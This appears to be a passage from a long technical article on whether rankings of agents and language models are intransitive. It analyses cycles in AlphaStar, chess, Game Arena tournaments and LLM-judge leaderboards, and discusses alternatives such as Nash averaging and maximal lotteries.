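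Agents in the middle of the ranking also tend to be in more cycles because each agent in a cycle of three must beat one of the others and lose to the other. An agent with w wins and l losses can therefore be in at most w × l cycles, which is zero for an agent that wins or loses every match. In a table of 1,000 agents, the limit is about 250,000 for an agent with an even record and 90,000 for one that wins nine matches in ten. Agents at the top and bottom would be in fewer cycles even if every match were decided by a coin toss.

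Czarnecki and colleagues' random tables show the same problem with Nash clusters. They gave each of 1,000 agents a normally distributed strength, and set each result to the difference in strength plus independent noise for that pair, which acts as a match-up effect. These tables also look like spinning tops. About 20 percent of such a table is cyclic, by the variance formula of Strang and colleagues. The match-up effects are equally large at all levels of strength, but the strongest and weakest agents have few close rivals, so these effects seldom reverse their results. A spinning top therefore doesn't prove that match-up effects are smaller among strong agents.

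AlphaStar's developers trained new agents to beat the old ones but did not train the old ones to defend themselves. The early agents therefore lost to nearly all the others and formed the bottom of the spinning top, although no agent in the table tried to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the table describes AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself.

Their best evidence for a narrow top comes from tic-tac-toe, where they considered all strategies that search to a given depth, so the result doesn't depend on a sample of strategies. They calculated how long a cycle the signalling construction guarantees, and found that this length falls rapidly as the search gets deeper. It is only a lower limit on the longest cycle, and only for one small game.

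Cluster size also matters for training. If a population contains an entire Nash cluster, any new agent that beats every member must belong to an earlier, stronger cluster, because the cluster's equilibrium mix doesn't lose to any agent in its own cluster or a later one. Czarnecki and colleagues tested a related idea by starting with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a certain size, which differed between games, nearly all runs reached the best strategy. A population of one was enough when a single rating determined every result, while no population was large enough when the table was a single cyclic disc.

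### Human players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, applied the same two measures to more than a billion human games from the chess servers Lichess and FICS. They again found the spinning-top shape. They also report that players find it harder to improve at ratings where non-transitivity is higher.

Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players of similar rating into bins, and their table compares these bins rather than individual players. Averaging over many players hides most individual styles, so this method can't show whether particular people form cycles.

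Binning can also produce cycles by chance, because neighbouring bins are almost evenly matched. If two bins are 10 Elo points apart, the stronger one should win 51.4 percent of decisive games, but the weaker one would still be ahead after 100 such games about 35 percent of the time. Where two bins had not played each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used Elo's prediction, which always favours the higher-rated bin. Chance reversals therefore occur mostly between neighbouring bins that did play each other, and both measures include them along with real reversals.

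The link with improvement is weak evidence for the same reason, and Sanjaya and colleagues did not follow individual players over time. They suggest doing so in future work, though chess sites don't usually publish the necessary histories. *JiangJun* (2023), which is mainly about a program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), applies both measures to real games and also finds non-transitivity.

Bertrand and colleagues compared individual players and came to a different conclusion about chess. They took 4.7 million Lichess games in which a player rated at least 2400 met one rated at least 2200, and fitted a single disc to the results of pairs that had met often. With a cut-off of 80 games per pair, the disc was fully transitive. They did the same for 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games, where the disc looked less transitive than the chess one even with a cut-off of 200 games.

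The apparent cycles in chess may have disappeared at a higher minimum number of games per pair because they were noise, or because the higher cut-off removed pairs from the table, and with them the loops that could reveal a cycle. One could separate these explanations by keeping the same pairs throughout and varying only the number of games used from each. A transitive disc doesn't rule out a cycle either, because one disc can't represent both an order and a cycle. It shows only that the order is the stronger of the two patterns.

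### Language models in Game Arena

Game Arena is a platform on which language models play games against one another. Google DeepMind developed it with Google Cloud and Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes full tournaments in chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of deception. The models date from around the first poker tournament, and newer ones have since replaced them. That tournament's final leaderboard was due on 4 February (Google, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, 2026).

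| Game | Models | Amount of play | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 11 | 40 games per pair | Bradley-Terry rating |
| Werewolf | 8 | 31,472 games in total | rating that separates the roles |
| Poker | 10 | 20,000 hands per pair | chips won |

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues don't report a cyclic share for any of these games. They have released the game records, so others could calculate one.

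### Chess

The chess ratings run from 1325 for Gemini 3 Pro down to 0 for DeepSeek V3.2, a gap that corresponds to odds of about 2,000 to 1. The cyclic share is therefore likely to be small, even if some models do worse against particular opponents than their ratings predict. The three most closely rated models are Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and even they span 114 points. If Opus beats Sonnet and Sonnet beats Haiku, a cycle would require Haiku to win more than half its games against Opus, but the ratings imply that it would win only 34 percent.

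We can estimate the noise floor from the ratings alone. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true at these ratings and no game ended in a draw. If we add half a win to each side of every record, a tournament with 40 games per pair would still show an average cyclic share of between 5 and 6 percent. Somewhat less than half of this comes from chance results. The rest comes from the limited number of games, because even a 40–0 record gives adjusted log-odds of only 4.4, while the ratings imply 7.6 between the top and bottom models. A share of 5 percent in the real table would therefore be no evidence against using a single rating for each model.

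There are also reasons to expect few cycles. In Game Arena, all the models favoured the same chess opening, the Sicilian Defence. Czarnecki and colleagues give openings as an example of styles that do well against some opponents and badly against others, so a shared preference makes cycles from this source less likely. Many weak models also struggled to make legal moves, and a fourth illegal attempt in one turn lost the game. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game. A weakness like this helps nearly every opponent, so it lowers a model's rating without creating cycles.

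In a second tournament, each game started from one of 20 popular openings. The order of the eleven models stayed the same except that Gemini 3 Flash moved 10 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. This shows that the ratings are stable, but they could still mispredict particular pairs, since a model could have the same favourable match-up in both tournaments. Computing the cyclic part of each table would test this directly, by showing whether the same pairs deviate in the same direction.

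### Werewolf

Werewolf is a game between a team of two werewolves and a team of six other players. The werewolves know each other and try to eliminate the others, who must work out who the werewolves are. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted a win for one model over another whenever it scored higher in the same game, which in practice means that its team won and the other's lost. Over all 31,472 games, the resulting table is perfectly transitive. Elo, two voting methods and the main rating all rank the eight models in the same order.

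To check how reliable this result was, they drew 1,000 random samples of games with replacement, each as large as the original dataset. The samples contained 0.047 cycles on average, so at least 95 percent of them had none. When they drew only 1,000 games per sample, the average rose to 2.048 cycles. A smaller tournament would probably have shown cycles that would have disappeared with more games.

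The order of some neighbouring models is less certain than the absence of cycles. Gemini 3 Flash is only two Elo points ahead of GPT-5.2, so their order could easily change. But swapping two neighbours in a perfect order gives another perfect order. A single reversal creates a cycle only if the two models are at least two places apart. Reversals between neighbours create a cycle only if there are at least two of them. For example, if A, B and C are ranked in that order, there would be a cycle if B beat A and C beat B while A still beat C.

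Transitive results in Werewolf are only weak evidence that the models don't counter one another. Six other players also influence every result, and their effects average out over thousands of random line-ups. If one model were especially good at deceiving another, much of that advantage would disappear in the average. A transitive table also isn't necessarily additive, so Elo may still mispredict how often one model beats another.

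Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also looked at models as teammates. Eight models form 28 pairs, and one pair beats another if both of its members win and both members of the other pair lose. A method similar to Nash clustering sorted the pairs into only six groups, whereas a strict ranking would give 28. The researchers suspect that missing data explains the small number of groups, because 368 of the table's 756 entries are empty.

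More games would fill few of the 368 empty entries, because 336 of them are between pairs that share a model, and such pairs can never beat each other under this definition. The method treats each empty entry as a tie, so pairs that share a strong model can end up in the same group even if there is no cycle. The six groups are therefore not good evidence of intransitivity among teams.

### Poker

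In the poker tournament, results could depend more on which models were paired. The two models in a match played 100 hands in a row and could read the full history of those hands, including the opponent's cards. They were instructed to exploit the opponent's habits. To reduce the effect of luck, they also played each sequence of deals with the seats and cards swapped.

The main measure was the number of big blinds won per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Because one player's gain is the other's loss and every pair played practically the same number of hands, this average ranks the models exactly as HodgeRank would if applied to chips. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also counted who won more matches, and this gave a rather different picture:

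| Model | Big blinds per 100 hands | Results by matches won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | ahead of all nine opponents |
| o3 | +29.7 | behind only GPT-5.2, level with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | ahead of three opponents |
| Gemini 3 Pro | -15.2 | 35 percent against GPT-5 mini |
| GPT-5 mini | -94.9 | ahead of two opponents |

GPT-5.2 is the Condorcet winner by matches, with win rates between 57 and 76 percent against the other models, and it also won the most chips. GPT-5 mini lost the most chips by far, more than the 75 big blinds per 100 hands that a player would lose by folding every hand. But it won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55 percent against Gemini 3 Flash.

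Results can show a cycle only if they all use the same measure, and these results mix chips with matches won. The two measures can disagree even with only two players. Suppose one player wins 65 percent of matches by 20 big blinds each and loses the other 35 percent by 100 each. This player wins most matches but loses an average of 22 big blinds per match. *LLM Poker Arena*, a small project with six models, describes the same pattern in single hands. One model had many small wins and a few very large losses, and ended up 158,979 chips down.

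Grok 4, by contrast, came third by chips although it had a winning record against only three opponents. One of them was GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90 percent of matches. If we add up each model's averages against its nine opponents, Grok 4 gained 244 big blinds per 100 hands and GPT-5 mini lost 854. Grok 4's third place may therefore depend largely on its winnings from one very weak player.

There may also be a real cycle in matches won. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 mini, which beat both Gemini models. If either Gemini model beat Grok 4, it forms a cycle with Grok 4 and GPT-5 mini. Grok 4 had winning records against three opponents. Without a cycle or a tie, those three must be GPT-5 mini and the two Gemini models, and Grok 4 must have lost to both DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which lost chips overall. The results that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues discuss in their text fit either possibility.

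A cycle that relied on GPT-5 mini's 55 percent result against Gemini 3 Flash would be less convincing than one that relied on its result against Gemini 3 Pro. If each run of 100 hands counts as one match, each pair played 200 matches, and the standard error for an even match-up is about 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's lead over Flash could then be due to chance, while its lead over Pro is more than four standard errors.

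### Different games, different orders

Even if one number per model fitted each game perfectly, it could still fail across games. Eight models took part in all three, and this is how they ranked among themselves, using chips for poker:

| Model | Chess | Werewolf | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 6 | 7 |
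| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The chess and poker rankings put 13 of the 28 pairs of models in opposite orders, close to the average of 14 for two unrelated rankings. The poker and Werewolf rankings differ on 12 pairs, and the chess and Werewolf rankings on 7. The two chess tournaments used different openings, but their rankings differed on only one of 55 pairs, so noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain most of the differences between games.

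We can split this table into skill and remainder as we split the earlier table of agents and tasks. The average rank accounts for 52 percent of the squared variation, and specialisation for the other 48 percent. The average rank would account for a third even if the three rankings were random, so the common skill in this small sample is modest.

The overall winner depends on how we combine the games. GPT-5.2 has the best average rank, but Gemini 3 Pro ranks above each other model in at least two of the three games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues plan to develop a combined rating based on Bradley-Terry models. The resulting ranking would depend on which games they include and how they weight them, so adding a second card game could change the leader even if no model played differently.

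## Are language model rankings built on judged comparisons intransitive?

In Game Arena, the rules of each game decided who won. Most language model leaderboards instead have a judge, either a person or another model, pick the better of two models' responses to the same prompt. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on such a leaderboard, the cause may be the judge, the mix of prompts or the models themselves.

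### Where a cycle can come from

Given one prompt and one fixed answer from each of three models, a judge that scored every answer and preferred the higher score could never produce a cycle, so any cycle comes from how the judge compares answers. One cause is position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle among three identical answers if A comes first against B, B against C, and C against A. If the order within each pair is random, a cycle occurs in 2 of the 8 equally likely arrangements, or 25 percent of the time.

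The models can cause a cycle because their answers vary. Suppose a flawless judge scores answers from 1 to 9, and each model gives one of three equally likely answers:

| Model | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 5 of 9 possible pairings.

A mix of prompts can produce a cycle even if every type of prompt has a clear order. Suppose a third of the prompts are about coding, a third about writing and a third about maths, and each type follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly:

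| | Coding | Writing | Maths | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | none |
| A beats B | 90% | 1% | 90% | 60% |
| B beats C | 90% | 90% | 1% | 60% |
| C beats A | 1% | 90% | 90% | 60% |

The cyclic share is zero for each type of prompt and 100 percent for the pooled table. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, with voters in place of prompt types. The cycle disappears if coding makes up more than about 45 percent of the prompts and the other types share the rest equally, because A then beats C and the pooled order is A, B, C. Averaging the three log-odds matrices instead of pooling verdicts would also remove the cycle, since an average of additive tables is always additive. In this example, the average would be zero for every pair.

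### Cycles on single prompts

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles in the verdicts of two older models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. It used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline model. The judge's preference was a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the labels of the two answers. Xu and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the results.

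Their first measure is the percentage of instructions on which the verdicts for three models don't fit any consistent ranking. They treat preferences between 0.475 and 0.525 as ties, so the measure also includes contradictions such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. Of the 27 possible combinations of wins, losses and ties, 14 are contradictory, and only two of those are true cycles.

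Near-ties can therefore look non-transitive even if the judge is additive. Suppose its preference is 0.52 for A over B and 0.52 for B over C. Under additivity, its preference for A over C must be 0.54. The first two verdicts count as ties and the third as a win, so the instruction counts as non-transitive.

Xu and colleagues chose four trios with large or small gaps in strength and also repeated the count without the tie band:

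| Trio, with AlpacaEval win rates | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% |
| Yi-34B (30%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%), GPT-4 (22%) | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% |

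GPT-4-Turbo's judgments contradicted each other most often on the closest trio, and most of these contradictions involved ties. Without the tie band, GPT-3.5-Turbo's contradiction rate also fell, to 2 percent or less.

Xu and colleagues' second measure, which doesn't use ties, compares the observed preference for each pair with the one the Bradley-Terry model would predict from the other two pairs. In log-odds, the two differ by the triangle's curl, so the measure tests additivity. Across the four trios, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and was always about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

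To see how much position bias contributes, Xu and colleagues separated out the instructions on which all three verdicts stayed the same when the answers swapped places. They still found some contradictions there, and concluded that the judge's own reasoning is non-transitive too. But the paper's counts for GPT-4-Turbo imply that only 2 of its 180 contradictions across the four trios were on such instructions, which is very little evidence that the judge has rock-paper-scissors preferences. In the other 178, at least one verdict changed with the order. Those cases also depend on how close the answers were, because even a slight position bias can flip a verdict between nearly equal answers.

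Using only one randomly chosen order per pair shows how many strict cycles the swaps prevent. Without the tie band, the rates were:

| | One random order | Both orders, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, first trio in the table above | 5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, last trio | 9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, all four trios | 19–20% | at most 2% |

With one random order, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles came close to the 25 percent expected from a judge that always picks the first answer. Its rate was low after the swaps, but Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then decide its verdicts. The low rate doesn't make it a good judge, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would never form a cycle.

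Including a checklist of criteria in the judge's instructions slightly reduced contradictions. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased contradictions, and letting it declare ties increased both.

### From single prompts to a leaderboard

Contradictions on single prompts needn't make a leaderboard intransitive, because a leaderboard averages over hundreds of prompts and cycles in opposite directions cancel. Even if all the strict cycles in the closest trio ran in the same direction, they would shift each win rate by only about 1.4 percentage points compared with even verdicts on those prompts.

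Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge all pairs of 20 models. None of the 1,140 trios formed a cycle, but they give an example of a subtler violation. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50 percent, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. Under additivity, GPT-4-Turbo should then beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, but it won 72 percent.

The paper doesn't report a cyclic share, but we calculated one of 0.6 percent in log-odds for the top eleven models from its printed win rates. The typical cyclic entry is 0.05, or a little over one percentage point for an even match-up. The share is low partly because the models vary widely in strength, but even among the last five of the eleven, where no model beats another more than 55 percent of the time, it is only about 3 percent.

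Even this small cyclic part may be noise. With 805 independent yes-or-no verdicts per pair, chance alone would give the eleven models a squared cyclic size of about 0.26, and the observed size is 0.17. The size expected from chance is probably lower than 0.26, because the judge's preferences are graded and all pairs involve the same answers. Whether or not the cyclic part is noise, one rating per model reproduces this table almost perfectly.

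Nevertheless, the ranking changed when Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline. Only 20 percent of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61 percent of the models had the same position in a given pair of rankings. GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4-Turbo when the baseline was Llama-3-70B, but below it when the baseline was Claude 3 Opus.

An additive table would give the same order with every baseline, so these changes show departures from additivity, but the departures can be tiny. Against Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o's win rate was 68 percent and GPT-4-Turbo's was 67 percent. When models are this close, a one-point shift can swap them, and each swap changes two positions.

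Xu and colleagues propose a round robin with Bradley-Terry ratings instead of a single baseline. They compared both methods with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. Their correlations correspond to these numbers of misordered pairs out of 190:

| | One baseline | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw preferences | 35 | 30 |
| Adjusted for answer length | 17 | 13 |

The round robin corrected four or five pairs, while adjusting for answer length corrected 17 or 18. The judge's bias toward long answers, which causes no cycles, distorted the ranking much more than the choice of baseline did.

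The round robin improves the ranking by averaging over many opponents, but it needs far more comparisons. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest placing each new model with a kind of binary search. They compare it first with a model near the middle of the ranking, then with others closer to its estimated strength. This takes about log₂ M opponents for a leaderboard of M models, and the resulting rankings matched the human ranking about as well as the full round robin's did.

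### Filtering out cyclic prompts

In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) try to make rankings more consistent by discarding the prompts that produce the most cycles. They started with the 80 questions in the benchmark MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories, and had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each. Twenty models answered all five versions of each question, and a judge compared every pair of answers to the same version, so each version has its own table of 190 verdicts.

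Huang and colleagues count the cycles of three and four models in each table, leaving out cycles made up only of ties. In each category, they keep the 25 of 50 tables with the fewest cycles and fit Bradley-Terry ratings to random sets of 20 tables from those 25.

Paraphrasing alone usually increased the number of cycles. Huang and colleagues think it reveals contests that really are close. The retained tables have fewer cycles because the method selects them for that, and the paper doesn't give an overall figure for the reduction. Its main test is agreement with human rankings from Arena, on a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 the reverse:

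| Tables used | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 in each category | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| The 25 least cyclic | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| The two least cyclic versions of each question | 0.070 | 0.076 |

Filtering helped on average, but nearly all of the gain for GPT-5 came from two categories, extraction and writing. That gain disappeared when every question had to keep two versions, so much of the gain may come from dropping difficult questions entirely. GPT-5 also judged each pair in only one order, so some of the discarded cycles may reflect position bias.

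The paper also supports filtering with a theorem. Suppose each verdict is independently correct with probability 1/2 + p, and the true order follows from a majority vote over several tables. For a large number n of models, recovering the whole order takes about

4 log n / log(1/(1 - 4p²))

tables, but only half as many if none of them contains a cycle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that finding enough such tables may require discarding many more. With 20 models and verdicts that are 90 percent correct, only about one table in 50 million would be free of cycles. In practice, the method keeps the least cyclic half.

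Filtering individual prompts can't remove a cycle caused by the prompt mix. In the example with coding, writing and maths, a judge that always preferred the stronger model would produce no cycle on any prompt. The filter would therefore discard nothing, and the pooled table would still be cyclic. Huang and colleagues recognise that stable differences between tasks can leave an inconsistency that no filtering removes.

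They also checked how well the Bradley-Terry model fits, using four diagnostics, including the size of the cyclic part. With GPT-5 as judge and no filtering, two of the eight categories failed at least two diagnostics. After filtering, none did. The improvement is partly circular because the filter removes the tables that contradict an order, so the unfiltered result is more informative. On held-out questions, Bradley-Terry ratings predicted the verdicts at least as well on average as each pair's own past win rate, though those win rates came from few verdicts.

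### How often judges form circular triads

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted cycles when language models judged people instead of other models' answers. Three small open models decided which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. The paper reports a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by the largest possible number. Converted into percentages of all trios, the results are:

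| Task | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people needing housing | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Families needing housing | 3.4% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Emergency patients | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Random verdicts would give 25 percent. Each comparison used one random order, so these rates include position bias as well as close cases.

A low rate of circular triads didn't guarantee a stable ranking. Pokharel and colleagues ran each judge twice on different random samples of pairs. Qwen had the most circular triads on all three tasks, yet its two rankings were the most similar.

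They also found that the rate stayed roughly constant as the number of people grew, and took this as evidence that the judges' errors don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. In their version of that model, new people extend the range of strengths, so most comparisons become easy and the rate falls. But they formed their smaller groups by sampling at random from the full set of people. A random sample has the same expected rate as the full set whatever the judge is like, so the constant rate isn't evidence against Bradley-Terry.

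### Human votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared four ranking methods on two datasets of human votes between language models. The Chatbot Arena dataset had 244,978 votes on 57 models. The SLAM dataset had 2,858 votes on 11 models, with nearly the same number of comparisons for each model.

Two of the methods were Elo and Bradley-Terry. The others were Glicko, which adds an uncertainty to each rating, and a Markov chain, which simulates walkers that usually move from the loser of a random match to the winner and ranks models by how often the walkers visit them. To measure how well a ranking preserves transitivity, Daynauth and colleagues took trios in which i beat j and j beat k by majority, and counted how often the ranking put them in that order. To measure prediction, they used an F1 score, where 1 is best, for the number of wins in a held-out quarter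 of the votes:

| | Elo | Bradley-Terry | Glicko | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trios in order, Arena | 68% | 77% | 57% | 51% |
| Trios in order, SLAM | 53% | 57% | 53% | 52% |
| F1 score, Arena | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| F1 score, SLAM | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Elo predicted best on Arena, but Daynauth and colleagues advise against it because it depends on the step size K and the order of the votes. In one test, they twice averaged Elo ratings over 10,000 random orders of the SLAM votes, and two models about 14 points apart swapped places between the two runs. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry otherwise.

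How much the methods differ seems to depend largely on which models are compared and how often. Rank correlations between methods were 0.89 to 0.99 on SLAM but 0.74 to 0.94 on Arena, where some models had over thirty times as many votes as others.

Daynauth and colleagues also counted 393 three-model cycles on Arena (1.3 percent of all trios) and 19 on SLAM (12 percent). A trio counts as free of cycles if any two of its models were never compared, which may lower Arena's figure. On SLAM, each pair had only about 52 votes. With that few, a model that truly wins 55 percent of its comparisons with an opponent would trail about a quarter of the time, so many of the 19 cycles could be due to chance.

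The paper applies Kendall and Babington Smith's test and concludes that the inconsistencies are statistically insignificant. But the test shows only that there are fewer cycles than there would be if every vote were a coin toss, not whether 393 cycles is more than the Bradley-Terry model would produce by chance with the same schedule.

Daynauth and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Luo and Liu don't report a noise-corrected cyclic share for the Arena votes. Luo and Liu measured how votes differed between languages. Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model on Arena data, which suggests that the votes are not exactly additive, but a dataset this large can reveal departures too small to matter. A bootstrap using Arena's actual schedule could estimate the share.

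### Designs that separate the causes

A cycle in judged comparisons is evidence about the models only after an evaluator has ruled out the other explanations. Each cause leaves a different pattern:

| Cause | What an evaluator would see |
|---|---|
| Position bias | The cycle disappears when the judge sees each pair in both orders. |
| Chance and near-ties | The cycle disappears or changes direction when the judge repeats its verdicts. |
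| The judge's criteria | The same three answers keep forming the same cycle in both orders. |
| Prompt mix | The cycle appears in the pooled table but not within any prompt type. |
| Varying answers | The cycle appears in win rates on one prompt, although any three fixed answers fit an order. |

An evaluator should first keep the answers fixed and swap the order in which the judge sees them, then have the judge repeat its verdicts. At temperature 0, a model judge may repeat the same mistake, so the repeats need some variation. In one experiment, for example, Huang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and rephrased the instructions to M-Prometheus-14B. They were testing their filter, but the same design could show which cycles remain when the wording changes.

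The next step is to compute a separate table for each prompt type. Each table has fewer prompts than the pooled one, so it needs its own noise floor. The bootstrap should resample whole prompts, keeping all the verdicts on each prompt together. If a cycle remains within one type, the type may still be too broad. For example, "coding" could combine debugging, where A is best, with web design, where B is best.

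The number of verdicts needed rises quickly. Xu and colleagues' 20-model table, with two orders and two calls per order, took about 612,000. An evaluator can avoid most of these by repeating verdicts only for the trios that form a cycle in the first round, as long as the evaluator uses only the repeats to decide whether the cycle is real.

On Arena, visitors write their own prompts and usually vote once, so nobody can repeat a vote under the same conditions. Analysts can still separate the votes by language or topic. Analysts would need several people to judge the same answers to find out whether a cycle comes from the models or the voters.

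## What can be reported in place of one ranking?

When a table contains a cycle, no ranking can place every agent above all those it usually beats. Some alternatives to a single rating still score each agent, but using only a few opponents. Others rank every agent, which hides the cycle, or name a group of leaders without ranking its members.

In the four-agent example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 1 (a 73 percent win probability), and all three beat D with log-odds of 2 (88 percent).

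### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which scores agents against a mix of the strongest opponents. To find the mix, they treat the log-odds matrix as a game in which two players each choose an agent, or a probability for every agent. One player's payoff is the expected log-odds of its agent beating the other's. In this game, an equilibrium is a mix p that no agent beats on average:

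the sum over j of X_ij p_j ≤ 0 for every agent i.

The sum on the left is agent i's Nash average. Several mixes may satisfy the condition, so the method uses the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most even.

In the example, D gets no weight because A, B and C all beat it. The other three must get a third each, because if the mix contained more A than B, for instance, C would beat it on average. The Nash averages are therefore 0 for A, B and C, and -2 for D.

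Extra copies of D also get no weight, so they don't change the scores, although enough of them would make the cyclic share look negligible. If we copy A instead, the two copies split A's weight of one third and every score stays the same. But the row averages change from a three-way tie to 0.6 for C, 0.4 for each A and 0.2 for B.

If the table is additive, the highest-rated agent gets all the weight, or shares it if several tie, and each agent's Nash average is the gap between its rating and the top rating. A Condorcet winner also gets all the weight, so only the results against it count. In the table with win rates of 0.55 and 0.95, player 1 correctly comes first. But players 2 and 3 tie, because each wins 45 percent of its games against player 1 and player 2's 95 percent win rate against player 3 has no effect.

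Small changes in the data can also change the scores a lot. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B and B beats C 82 percent of the time (log-odds of 1.5), while A and C are almost even. If C has the slightest edge over A, the three agents form a cycle and all score 0. If A has the slightest edge over C, A gets all the weight and B's score drops to -1.5, which ranks B below C even though B beats C 82 percent of the time.

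Balduzzi and colleagues prove a weaker kind of stability. If a mix of agents is unbeatable in a slightly inaccurate table, no agent actually beats it by more than the table's largest error, measured in log-odds. This helps when choosing a mix of agents to use, but it doesn't make the individual scores stable.

When agents are evaluated on tasks, one player picks a mix of agents and the other picks the mix of tasks that is hardest for those agents. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues used this version to compare 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. They found that the human tied for first, and concluded that programs had seemed better than people because the collection contained too many games that suited programs.

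That result is now mainly of historical interest, but a later reanalysis in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) found a more lasting problem. It applied Nash averaging to eight programs on the same number of Atari games. Only four games received any weight, and four programs tied for first. Adding a human and a random player moved the weight to a different set of four games, with only Breakout in both sets.

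### Tasks and games as voters

Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents. Only the order within each task matters, so scores on different tasks don't need a common scale. Nash averaging, which does need one, would put all its weight on Skiing if given raw Atari scores, because every program scores below -10,000 on that game.

Of the voting rules they compare, they favour maximal lotteries. Let M_ij be the number of voters who prefer i to j, minus the number who prefer j to i. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p with

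the sum over j of M_ij p_j ≤ 0 for every agent i.

This is the equilibrium condition from Nash averaging, with vote margins instead of log-odds. Its advantage over other voting rules is the combination of properties it guarantees:

| Rule | Ranks a Condorcet winner first | Unaffected by copied agents | Consistent when groups of voters merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, plurality | no | no | yes |
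| Copeland, Kemeny | yes | no | no |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | yes | yes | no |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes |

(Plurality counts first places, and Copeland counts the opponents that an agent beats. Ranked pairs and Schulze are two ways of resolving cycles by giving priority to the strongest majorities.)

The last column means that if the same agent wins on two separate groups of tasks, it also wins on the two groups combined. No deterministic rule can satisfy this condition and also always choose the Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries can do both because they return probabilities.

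Lanctot and colleagues rank all the agents by removing every agent with a positive probability and repeating the calculation on the rest. In the four-agent example, A, B and C form the first level and D forms the second. This procedure resembles the Nash clustering described earlier.

On Atari, Rainbow beat each of the seven other programs on a majority of games, and all nine voting rules ranked it first. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner among 25 older models. But Nash averaging put 86.5 percent of its weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 wasn't first, and ranked GPT-3.5-turbo level with GPT-4.

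The evidence that voting predicts better than Elo is weak. In the 2023 paper, Copeland's rule predicted the finishing order of Diplomacy games significantly better than Elo. But in the later paper on Soft Condorcet Optimization, Lanctot and colleagues fitted Elo by full maximum likelihood and used a slightly different test, and the two methods tied. They couldn't run maximal lotteries on this dataset because a table of 52,958 players has 2.8 billion entries.

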